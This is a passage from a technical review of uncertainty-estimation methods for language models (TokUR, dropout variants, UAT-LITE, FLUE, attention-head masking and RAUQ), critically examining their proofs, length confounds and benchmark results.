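Zhang and colleagues call the resulting distribution an approximate posterior, but they chose its width by hand and did not use training data to estimate how well determined each weight is. When they tried several values of σ on Llama-3.2-1B, all three scores rose steadily with σ, then sharply once it passed about 0.2. With too little noise, the epistemic score ranked errors no better than log-likelihood did, and with too much, all three scores became worse at ranking errors. They chose σ using benchmark problems that also appear in their main results, so a user with a different model might need labelled answers to set it.

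### What the unbiasedness result proves

Zhang and colleagues prove that the summed score is an unbiased estimate of the uncertainty over answers. If one samples many answers to the same question, their average score approaches the entropy (or mutual information), which can't be computed directly because there are too many possible answers to list. The proof requires sampling the answers from the copies' averaged predictions. TokUR samples them from the unperturbed model, so its average only approximates the entropy or mutual information.

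The result doesn't show that the score predicts error. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model assigns A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy over answers is 0.69 nats, and the total score is 0.69 whether the model outputs A or B. The score estimates the entropy exactly, but it doesn't distinguish the wrong answer from the right one.

At every position of a longer answer, a token's score likewise depends on the text before it and not on the token the model then writes. A mistake can therefore change the score only by making later tokens more or less predictable. The score can still rank errors if mistakes tend to occur where the model was already unsure. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.2-1B had to subtract 7,200 from 9,600 but wrote the numbers in the wrong order, and its uncertainty was high at that point. But this is one of four examples they selected.

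They also acknowledge that a score from a single answer has high variance, and that adding up token scores may miss logical inconsistencies between steps.

### Fresh noise at every token

The proof assumes that the model's weights are drawn again for each token. If one set of weights is instead drawn and kept for the whole answer, a set that gave the earlier tokens a high probability should count for more at the later ones.

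The epistemic score depends on whether the noise is drawn afresh at every token or once for the whole answer. Suppose there are two copies of the model and an answer of ten tokens, with two options for each token. At every token, one copy gives the first option a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. With fresh draws, each token contributes 0.37 nats of mutual information, so the answer scores 3.7. If one copy writes the whole answer, the first few tokens largely reveal which copy it is, and the total mutual information can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. TokUR thus counts the same disagreement at every token, so its score grows with the length of the answer.

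Zhang and colleagues argue that the alternative is incompatible with how LLMs generate text, although one could compute it by reweighting the copies after each token. They compared the two versions using Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With fresh draws, the model got more problems right, whichever of the three scores helped to select its answers. This result is a practical reason to make the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption describes the model's uncertainty correctly.

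### Results on mathematics problems

Zhang and colleagues mainly compare TokUR with Self-Certainty and DeepConf, which need no perturbed copies of the model. Self-Certainty measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, and DeepConf uses the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Both average over the answer. The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong solutions from right ones. For DeepScaleR, a collection of difficult problems, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 of the problems.

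| Model and dataset | TokUR, total | Self-Certainty | DeepConf | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.825 | 0.764 | 0.719 | 0.554 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepScaleR | 0.853 | 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.846 | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.802 | 0.809 | 0.819 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepScaleR | 0.761 | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.602 |

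All the models are instruction-tuned. TokUR had a clear lead on the two harder datasets, while DeepConf was best on the easier GSM8K.

A high AUROC over a whole dataset can come partly from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones, because the model makes more mistakes on hard questions. When Zhang and colleagues measured AUROC separately at each difficulty level with Llama-3.2-1B, it fell on harder questions.

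### How much the copies' disagreement adds

Leaving the epistemic part out of the total score makes almost no difference. With Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the total and aleatoric scores both had an AUROC of 0.806. On GSM8K and DeepScaleR, the two differed by less than 0.001. With Qwen2.5-7B, the aleatoric score was slightly better than the total on all three datasets.

The epistemic part, the mutual information, matters so little because it is small. For weak noise, it grows roughly with the square of σ, so its share of the total uncertainty depends partly on the σ the researcher chooses.

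The noise seems to add little to the aleatoric score either. Averaged over tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.570 on MATH500, compared with 0.571 for the entropy of the unperturbed model. The two were also close on DeepScaleR (0.560 and 0.561) and GSM8K (0.709 and 0.712). If the same holds when the scores are summed over tokens, the sum of the unperturbed model's entropies could perform nearly as well as TokUR. Zhang and colleagues don't include that sum among their baselines.

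Raising the temperature at which Llama-3.2-1B sampled its answers increased the aleatoric score but left the epistemic score about the same, as one would hope if the epistemic score measures something other than spread. When averaged over tokens, the epistemic score also ranked errors better than the aleatoric score on MATH500 (0.616 against 0.570) and DeepScaleR (0.621 against 0.560), though worse on GSM8K (0.660 against 0.709). But TokUR normally sums the scores over tokens, and the summed epistemic score ranked errors worst of the three scores on all three datasets. The same was true with Qwen2.5-7B.

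### Summed scores and answer length

A score computed as a sum has more terms when the answer is longer. To test the effect of length, Zhang and colleagues computed each score as both an average and a sum, and also used the number of tokens alone as an uncertainty score. The results below are for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Score | MATH500, average | MATH500, sum | GSM8K, average | GSM8K, sum | DeepScaleR, average | DeepScaleR, sum |
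|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokUR, total | 0.571 | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.616 | 0.797 | 0.660 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.829 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.690 | 0.737 | 0.538 | 0.826 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.712 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.213 |
| Number of tokens | – | 0.763 | – | 0.657 | – | 0.787 |

On MATH500 and DeepScaleR, TokUR's average is not much better than guessing, and token count alone gives most of its sum's improvement over chance. Length has the opposite effect on Self-Certainty, which measures confidence, so summing it makes long answers look more reliable. The summed score's AUROC on MATH500 falls to 0.238, almost exactly 1 minus the AUROC of length.

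In the log-likelihood row, the sum is equivalent to the MSP baseline. TokUR's total score beat that sum by only 0.009 to 0.014 with this model, and by 0.007 to 0.011 with Llama-3.1-8B. TokUR's large lead in the main comparison therefore comes mostly from comparing a sum with an average.

Summing doesn't always help. A sum is the average times the length, so its logarithm is the logarithm of the average plus that of the length. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) analyses a simple model in which these two terms are independent and normally distributed among right answers, and also among wrong ones. In this model, multiplying by length lowers the AUROC if the average ranks errors better than chance and right answers are typically at least as long as wrong ones. On mathematics, TokUR benefits from summing because wrong solutions tend to be longer.

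However, length and average uncertainty don't fully explain TokUR's result. On MATH500, length has an AUROC of 0.763 and average uncertainty has one of 0.571. Under the same assumptions of independence and normality, a weighted sum of their logarithms could reach at most about 0.77, but TokUR's sum reached 0.806. The two are probably related in a way that makes the sum more informative than either alone. Most of this benefit doesn't require noise, since summed log-likelihood reached 0.794.

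Zhang and colleagues also tested TokUR on logic puzzles, code and FactScore, a benchmark that checks the individual facts in a long text. Length may mean something different in FactScore, because a long biography contains more claims than a short one and would have a higher summed score even if each claim were just as reliable.

### Tests that control for length

Dividing by length is a crude control, because easy tokens can dilute the uncertain ones. A better test compares answers of similar length. In *U-Space* (2026), Braun, Loose and colleagues ran this test on three newer reasoning models, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and Magistral 1.1. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, one on olympiad mathematics, one on trivia and two that each span many academic subjects. They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within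 each group, and averaged the results.

| Score | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Average entropy, unperturbed model | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |

TokUR had the highest ordinary AUROC of these five scores, but it was only 0.01 higher than that of length. Among responses of similar length, TokUR fell below average entropy, which needs no perturbed copies. TokUR still scored 0.651 on Gemma 4, close to the 0.661 of average entropy, but only 0.542 on Magistral.

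This is the best evidence on TokUR from outside the original team, but it isn't an exact replication. Braun and colleagues added the noise to the query and value matrices instead of the query and key matrices, and they tested only the epistemic score. They also kept σ at 0.1 for models several times larger than the ones it was chosen for.

They then checked whether irrelevant text raises the scores. Gemma 4 answered 24 short factual questions, such as the color of snow, with an empty reasoning section. They filled that section with longer and longer counting sequences (1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000 in one condition) and confirmed each time that the model would still give the same answer. TokUR's score and the summed log-likelihood loss kept rising, so a sum can make an answer look doubtful even when the model is certain of it. The averaged scores instead moved towards the value of the counting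 text, because easy tokens outnumbered all others, so averaging can hide real uncertainty.

The length of a response can itself be a strong predictor of errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the AUROC of length alone on MATH500 ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models, with and without training for reasoning. TokUR's best result on that dataset in the tables above is 0.846, though with different models. Signals that seem unrelated to length can also depend on it. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B, which fell to 0.474 after an adjustment for length.

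Length can help find errors, but tokens are easy to count, so a method that needs perturbed copies has to provide information beyond length. Other scores show that this is possible. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) computes a form of entropy from 32 solutions that the model generates in parallel. For the longest quarter of solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 73% in the less uncertain half and 34% in the more uncertain half.

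### Choosing among several answers

An uncertainty score can also help a model choose among its own answers. Zhang and colleagues generated 512 answers to each question and drew N of them at random. They kept the 10% with the lowest uncertainty and took a vote among these, either counting all answers equally or giving more weight to the more certain ones.

| Model and dataset | One answer | Log-likelihood, N = 16 | TokUR, epistemic, N = 16 | Log-likelihood, N = 512 | TokUR, epistemic, N = 512 |
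|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 44.4% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 25.6% | 26.4% | 28.3% | 39.0% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 85.7% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 48.6% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

These results are from the equal vote. The weighted vote gave almost identical results, so the benefit came from discarding uncertain answers, not from the weights. With N = 16, the filter leaves only one or two answers, so the method more or less picks the most certain one.

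The gains over log-likelihood are modest. The largest difference at N = 512 is ten questions, on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison also omits an ordinary majority vote over all N answers, which often improves accuracy without any uncertainty score. Part of the rise from 48.6% to 67.0% may therefore come from having more answers to vote on.

Even so, voting provides the best evidence that the copies' disagreement is useful. On MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, the epistemic score gave 52.4% accuracy at N = 16 and 67.0% at N = 512, compared with 51.3% and 65.2% for the total score. All the candidates in a vote answer the same question, so the score can't work just by tracking question difficulty. It could still work by ranking short answers higher, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test for that.

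Zhang and colleagues also used the scores while the model was still writing. Llama-3.2-1B developed 16 partial solutions to each MATH500 problem and, after every step, tended to continue those with better scores. Picking the best-scoring solution at the end gave an accuracy of 28.9% with the epistemic score, 27.9% with the total score, 26.3% with log-likelihood and 25.2% with the aleatoric score. They describe the gain as slight.

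## Interventions: which components and heads carry the signal

TokUR adds noise to query and key matrices, and ASMI switches off heads in a single layer. Both leave the feed-forward parts alone, although these usually have more parameters than the attention parts. To test whether attention is the better place to perturb, one has to perturb different parts of the same model and compare the results. Most such experiments use dropout, because a user can turn it on in one part of a transformer at a time.

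### Dropout in the attention and feed-forward parts

Attention dropout usually sets random attention weights to zero, so a position loses some of the information it would have received from other positions. Feed-forward dropout zeroes random entries of the vectors in the feed-forward layers. For both, the software normally scales up the surviving values to keep the average unchanged. ASMI is coarser because it removes a head's whole output. Kim and colleagues chose not to rescale the remaining heads.

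Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, compared the two kinds of dropout in 19 models with about 4 million to 355 million parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model on 800 true-or-false items and ran it 100 times on 200 test items at each dropout setting. Half the items paired a question and a short passage from SQuAD with either the right answer or an answer to a different question. The rest paired a scene from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with either its real continuation or a false one. The table shows the average accuracy of all 19 models, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

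| Attention dropout | Feed-forward dropout | SQuAD items | HellaSwag items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

On SQuAD, raising attention dropout from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered scores by 20 percentage points, and raising feed-forward dropout by the same amount lowered them by 25. This difference is weak evidence that the feed-forward part matters more, because both changes left the models close to guessing and the same dropout rate may not disturb the two parts equally.

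Caiado and Hahsler's results can't support their conclusion that dropout damages memory far more than reasoning. Accuracy on the HellaSwag "reasoning" items was at chance even without dropout, so it had no room to fall. The SQuAD items also don't test memory alone, because the model sees part of the passage and can reject many false answers that are the wrong type, such as a date in reply to a "who" question.

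They also report that dropout severely reduced accuracy in 53% of the models. Ten of the 19 models were more accurate without dropout than with the usual rate of 0.1, but one would expect about that many if dropout made no difference. Only three lost ten points or more. The worst, a RoBERTa model already trained on SQuAD, fell from 73.5% to 49.7%. These figures average the accuracies of single runs. In practice, one would average the runs' probabilities before choosing an answer, which may be more accurate.

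The study measures how much accuracy varies between runs, not whether predictions vary more on the questions a model gets wrong. For GPT-Neo-125M, accuracy didn't vary to three decimal places. If dropout hardly ever changes a model's answers, counting the changes gives almost every question the same uncertainty score.

### Attention and feed-forward noise for training probes

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared attention and feed-forward dropout as ways to help train probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's hidden state (its internal vector at a given position) to predict whether its answer is right. Training a probe requires some wrong answers, but a strong model makes few mistakes on easy questions, so they used dropout to make the model less accurate while training the probe. At test time, they turned dropout off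 and applied the probe to a single run of the original model.

They trained the probes on about 1,000 easy questions and tested them on two hard sets, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The comparison of the two kinds of dropout used only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got 24.7% of the GPQA questions and 36.6% of the MMLU-Pro ones right. Some probes read the hidden state before the answer and others after it.

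| Test set and position | No dropout, ECE | Attention, ECE | Feed-forward, ECE | No dropout, AUROC | Attention, AUROC | Feed-forward, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, before answer | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.585 | 0.550 | 0.592 | 0.449 |
| GPQA, after answer | 0.551 | 0.179 | 0.195 | 0.685 | 0.624 | 0.590 |
| MMLU-Pro, before answer | 0.565 | 0.125 | 0.361 | 0.558 | 0.563 | 0.486 |
| MMLU-Pro, after answer | 0.455 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.657 |

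Attention dropout gave better error rankings than feed-forward dropout in all four comparisons. It also gave much better calibration when the probe read the hidden state before the answer. When the probe read the hidden state after the answer, calibration was similar, and the probe trained without dropout ranked errors best.

Dropout seems mainly to make the probe less confident. This helps on hard questions, where the model is usually wrong, but it can hurt on easy ones. On ARC-Easy, where Llama got 92.9% right, attention dropout raised the ECE of the after-answer probe from 0.054 to 0.199.

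Hager and colleagues suggest that attention noise works better because it enters earlier and the rest of the model then processes it normally. This can explain only part of the difference. Attention comes before the feed-forward part within each layer, but noise from an early feed-forward part still passes through all the later layers. It is also unclear whether the two kinds of dropout disturbed the model equally. The final probe needs no perturbed copies, so the result concerns which noise produces hidden states that resemble those behind real mistakes, not which copies would disagree most usefully at test time.

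### Feeding dropout uncertainty back into attention

Monte Carlo dropout normally measures uncertainty only in a model's output. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to change attention inside BERT-type classifiers, without further training.

1. Run the model with dropout and record every token's embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of each embedding entry across the runs so far, and average over the entries. This gives the token's uncertainty U.
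3. In the next run, multiply the attention scores at that token's position by exp(−λU) before the softmax, where λ is a fixed number.
4. After ten runs, average the logits.

The default version of the formula shrinks all of a position's scores by the same factor, which makes its attention more even. For example, scores of 2 and −1 give attention weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and halving both scores gives 0.82 and 0.18. Hossain and colleagues describe this as giving less weight to unstable tokens, but the attention becomes more even whichever of the other tokens are unstable.

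They also tried a version in which each score depends on the uncertainty of the token that receives the attention. This can increase attention to an unstable token, because shrinking a negative score moves it up towards zero. If only the second token in the example is unstable and its score rises from −1 to −0.5, its weight rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

U may also be a poor measure of the model's knowledge. With a dropout rate of 0.1 and the usual rescaling, an embedding entry with value z has a standard deviation of |z|/3. Over many runs, U approaches one third of the average absolute value of the embedding's entries, which depends on the token and its position but not on the surrounding text.

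The table shows the ECE of a fine-tuned BERT model on three tasks. In SQuAD 2.0, the model predicts whether a passage contains the answer to a question. In MNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Dropout, rate of 0.1 throughout | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.101 |
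| Dropout, same rates as UAT-LITE | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| "Global" dropout, ten runs | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| UAT-LITE, ten runs | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| Ensemble of five fine-tuned models | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.089 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

Plain dropout did far worse than temperature scaling. Even its best version had more than twice the average ECE, and so did the ensemble.

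Changing the attention reduced the average ECE from 0.116 to 0.096 at the same dropout rates. Hossain and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain comes from the change in attention, not from dropout alone. However, "global" dropout, which leaves attention unchanged, beat UAT-LITE on all three tasks. After temperature scaling, UAT-LITE brought no further improvement on average.

UAT-LITE didn't improve the ranking of errors much either. One measure of this ranking is the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs. On MNLI, this average was 0.145 without dropout and 0.148 with either plain dropout or UAT-LITE. On SQuAD 2.0, it was 0.319 without dropout, 0.315 with plain dropout and 0.318 with UAT-LITE.

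The balance between calibration and accuracy did depend on where the change was made. Adjusting scores by the uncertainty of the token receiving attention gave the lowest ECE on SST-2 and MNLI but sharply reduced accuracy on SQuAD 2.0. Scaling the value vectors preserved accuracy best but improved calibration less. These results don't show that attention contains special information about errors, because more even attention may simply lower confidence, much as a higher temperature does.

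### Imitating dropout in a single run

Gao, Gong and colleagues, in *FLUE* (AAAI 2025), try to get the effect of Monte Carlo dropout from one run of an LLM. In the middle and upper layers, the hidden state often changes little from one layer to the next. FLUE selects a range of layers whose hidden states point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.75) and mixes these states, using separate random weights that add up to 1 for each entry of the vector. The model's output layer then processes the mixtures, and the entropy of its output serves as the token's uncertainty. A small trained network combines the token scores into a score for the whole answer.

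Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 in three successive layers. The weighted average is 1.02 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.90 with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If all three layers had the same value, every mixture would give that value. FLUE's randomness therefore reflects how much the hidden state is still changing between layers, whereas dropout's reflects the effect of removing some units.

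Gao and colleagues present a proof that FLUE and dropout give the same distribution in the limit where the layers become perfectly similar and the random weights become perfectly concentrated. But in that limit, every layer gets the same fixed weight, so all of FLUE's samples are identical. Dropout at a fixed rate would normally still produce different samples, so the two distributions could match only if dropout had no effect. The result therefore doesn't show that FLUE measures the same disagreement as dropout.

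FLUE had an average AUROC of 0.79 across eight models and five question sets, compared with 0.80 for Semantic Entropy, which needs several sampled answers. FLUE did better on trivia, search queries and SQuAD, and worse on arithmetic and biomedical questions. Its average was 0.84 on Llama 3 8B but only 0.64 on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, while Semantic Entropy scored 0.80 on one and 0.81 on the other.

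The results tables don't include Monte Carlo dropout or a version in which the small network receives ordinary token entropies instead of FLUE's scores. Without these comparisons, we can't rule out that the random mixing contributes little to FLUE's good results. FLUE also can't separate the effects of attention from those of the feed-forward parts, because each hidden state contains the output of both.

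### Switching off the most important heads

Masking single heads locates the signal more precisely. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which one head could switch a model's answer between what the prompt stated and what the model had memorised. To find the heads that matter for a particular token, they ran Qwen3-4B with 300 random masks on 500 examples from each of their four datasets, masking the same layer as in ASMI.

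For each mask, they measured the KL divergence between the prediction and the average prediction. A head's importance is the average divergence when the head is off minus the average when it is on. Because the masks switch each head off independently, the effects of the other heads cancel out on average.

They then took the 200 tokens with the highest mutual information (MI) and the 200 with the lowest in each dataset, and switched off each token's most important heads. The table shows how often the most probable token changed in the high-MI group.

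| Heads switched off | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 14% | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 32% | 35% |
| 4 | 36% | 19% | 41% | 57% |
| 8 | 43% | 25% | 42% | 63% |
| 16 | 43% | 25% | 31% | 61% |

In the low-MI group, turning off as many as 16 of the layer's 32 heads changed the prediction for at most 1% of tokens. High MI therefore identifies predictions that depend on this layer's heads.

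Part of this result follows from how the experiment selects tokens. A token has high MI because masking this layer's heads changes its prediction. The groups also differ in ordinary confidence. Among the tenth of tokens with the lowest MI, the model typically gave its first choice a probability above 0.99, so many small disturbances would have left these predictions unchanged. Switching off random heads for the same high-MI tokens, or comparing tokens with equal confidence, would show more clearly whether the selected heads are special.

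The dependence was usually spread over several heads. Kim and colleagues estimated that about ten heads contributed to a typical high-MI token. On the three datasets with passages, switching off even the eight most important heads left most high-MI predictions unchanged.

#### Fragility without better error ranking

When two or more heads were turned off, predictions changed most often on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall the answer, but the versions of ASMI ranked errors there no better than MSP. So a prediction can depend strongly on attention heads without that dependence indicating errors better than ordinary confidence does. This fits Kim and colleagues' explanation that masking disrupts the recall of correct and incorrect facts alike.

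Comparisons between datasets need some caution, because 200 tokens make up 18% of the tokens analysed on BabiQA but less than 3% on SQuAD. The SQuAD group is therefore more extreme, although its predictions changed least often. On TriviaQA's high-MI tokens, the model also spreads its probability over many alternatives, which may make its first choice easier to change.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether tokens with higher MI depend on fewer heads. They found weak positive correlations on CoQA (0.09), SQuAD (0.14) and BabiQA (0.14), and a negative one on TriviaQA (−0.10). They describe this as distinguishing fragility that accompanies errors from fragility that doesn't. But the correlations are between MI and the concentration of head importance, and neither measures whether the answer was right.

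A comparison of layers suggests that concentration isn't what makes the score useful. On CoQA, the correlation between MI and concentration rose to its highest value, 0.44, when the masked layer was four from the top. Near that depth, Sem-ASMI was worse at detecting errors, with a PRR of 0.41 compared with 0.52 at the usual layer.

The main missing comparison is between heads and feed-forward units in the same layer. Kim and colleagues say their hypothesis would fail if equally strong perturbations outside attention gave the same signal, but they report no such test. The evidence therefore shows that heads carry a signal, but not that heads carry it better than other components.

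### Heads that matter across a whole dataset

Kim and colleagues look for the important heads separately for each token. Gabetni and colleagues search across a whole dataset, and report that some heads are highly specialised for uncertainty and that pruning these can be especially harmful. Their OpenCLIP results fit this, since using unfamiliar images to choose heads improved detection and Taylor pruning worsened it.

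These claims are compatible with each token depending on about ten heads, because different tokens can depend on different heads. But a head that helps an image classifier detect unfamiliar pictures may be unrelated to errors in a text generator. The choice of heads also depends on the examples that define "unfamiliar". To show that a head is specialised for uncertainty in general, researchers would have to switch it off on other kinds of unfamiliar input and confirm that detection gets worse while accuracy stays the same.

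### Reading attention without changing it

RAUQ combines attention to the preceding token with token probabilities or entropies, and it involves no intervention. Perplexity uses the same token probabilities without attention, so comparing it with RAUQ's probability version gives a rough idea of what attention adds. Average token entropy is the corresponding baseline for the entropy version. The table shows the PRR results of Kim and colleagues, averaged over their four models.

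| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| RAUQ, probability version | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Average token entropy | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| RAUQ, entropy version | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The probability version of RAUQ did worse than perplexity on every dataset. The entropy version clearly did better than average entropy on CoQA and SQuAD, about the same on TriviaQA and worse on BabiQA. Attention therefore doesn't reliably help in this formula, though it may help with certain kinds of answer.

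Even where RAUQ does better, the attention weights may not be the reason. The formula also carries uncertainty from each token to the next and takes the highest score among several layers. Replacing the attention weight with a constant would separate the effect of attention from the other two. Hajji and colleagues' version comes close to this test because its attention term almost vanishes. It did about as well as the original on self-contradictory passages, so the particular head that RAUQ selects was evidently not essential there.

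Switching off a head can show that a prediction depends on it, which an attention pattern alone cannot. For example, a head might attend differently whenever a question is unusual, even if its output doesn't affect the answer. Its attention pattern could still predict errors well, because an uncertainty score only has to correlate with errors, not identify their cause.

Interventions can miss heads that duplicate one another. If several heads copy the same wrong name from the passage, masking one of them may leave the prediction unchanged and make it look robust, but their attention weights might show that they attended to the wrong sentence. Masking also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a changed prediction may reflect damage to the model rather than uncertainty about the answer.

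## Tests of whether the estimates add to ordinary confidence

A perturbation score may rank errors well only because it is high wherever the model's own confidence is low, in which case a user can get the same ranking from a single run of the unmodified model. Across tokens on CoQA, the mutual information of ASMI's masked copies had a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 with the unmasked model's entropy. TokUR's aleatoric score, averaged over tokens, had nearly the same AUROC as plain entropy.

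### The residual test

Kim and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the Sem-ASMI score that ordinary confidence can predict.

1. For every answer, compute MSP, the entropy of the unmasked model and the Sem-ASMI score.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the Sem-ASMI score from MSP and entropy.
3. Apply the regression to answers left out of the fit, and subtract the predicted score from the actual one.
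4. Compute the AUROC of the leftover for detecting wrong answers.

Suppose two answers have the same MSP and entropy, so the regression predicts the same score, 0.05, for both. If their actual scores are 0.03 and 0.12, the leftovers are −0.02 and 0.07. The AUROC is above 0.5 if wrong answers tend to have higher leftovers than correct ones.

Kim and colleagues also used a logistic model to predict errors from MSP and entropy, and measured how much the AUROC rose when they added Sem-ASMI.

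| Dataset and model | AUROC of the leftover | 95% interval | Rise in AUROC from adding Sem-ASMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.589 | 0.547 to 0.627 | 0.020 |
| BabiQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.603 | 0.558 to 0.641 | 0.019 |
| CoQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.549 | 0.501 to 0.595 | 0.018 |
| CoQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.517 | 0.472 to 0.560 | 0.007 |
| SQuAD, Qwen3-4B, one set of masks | 0.550 | 0.516 to 0.584 | 0.007 |
| SQuAD, Qwen3-4B, another set | 0.501 | 0.466 to 0.535 | 0.001 |
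| SQuAD, Qwen3-8B | 0.543 | 0.504 to 0.586 | 0.004 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.495 | 0.465 to 0.524 | −0.001 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.511 | 0.475 to 0.547 | 0.002 |

They count five of the six settings with passages as successes, with AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.60. But SQuAD with Qwen3-4B counts as a success only with the better of two sets of random masks. Scores from the two sets correlated at 0.95, so a small change in the scores was enough to erase the effect. In two other settings, the interval barely excludes 0.5. The effect is clear only on BabiQA, where it held for both models. On TriviaQA, where the model has to recall the answer, the leftover was at chance.

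The regression also seems to be linear, so it can miss a curved relation between the score and confidence. Suppose a score is the square of the entropy and therefore contains no new information. Three equally large groups of answers have entropies of 0, 1 and 2, and error rates of 10%, 20% and 60%. The best straight line through the scores (0, 1 and 4) leaves residuals of 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. These residuals detect errors with an AUROC of 0.58, about the same as Sem-ASMI's on BabiQA.

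Sem-ASMI may well have a curved relation to entropy, because it multiplies mutual information by 1 − A, and both factors tend to rise with entropy. If all the copies made the same prediction and no two tokens had similar meanings, 1 − A would be 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. That is 0.18 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 when they are equally likely, so 1 − A partly measures ordinary uncertainty.

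The second factor can't be the only source of the leftover, though, because mutual information alone had a leftover AUROC of 0.687 on BabiQA with Qwen3-8B, higher than Sem-ASMI's. The TriviaQA result also counts somewhat against the curvature explanation, since a curved relation might have left something there too. Repeating the test with a flexible curve instead of a straight line would give a firmer answer.

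Averaging the masked copies' predictions added almost nothing. The entropy of the averaged prediction ranked answers in almost the same order as the unmasked model's entropy, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 0.995 on three datasets. Sem-ASMI's PRR was 0.046 higher than the averaged entropy's on BabiQA and 0.093 higher on CoQA. Mutual information without the discount for similar meanings was not significantly better than the averaged entropy on either dataset.

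### Filtering confident errors

In a second test, which doesn't depend on a regression, Kim and colleagues took the half of Qwen3-4B's answers with the highest MSP. They then rejected the half of these with either the highest Sem-ASMI scores or the highest entropy. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Dataset | Confident half | After rejecting by Sem-ASMI | After rejecting by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
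| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

Sem-ASMI removed more confident errors than entropy on BabiQA and CoQA, and slightly fewer on TriviaQA. It brought no gain on SQuAD with this model. Entropy alone achieved about two thirds of Sem-ASMI's reduction on BabiQA and a little under half on CoQA.

These results come from small samples. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, and 250 answers remained after both steps. Among those, Sem-ASMI left 14 errors on BabiQA, against 23 for entropy, and 18 on CoQA, against 27. The difference is only nine errors on each dataset, although Sem-ASMI also did better than entropy when Kim and colleagues rejected a larger or smaller share of the confident answers.

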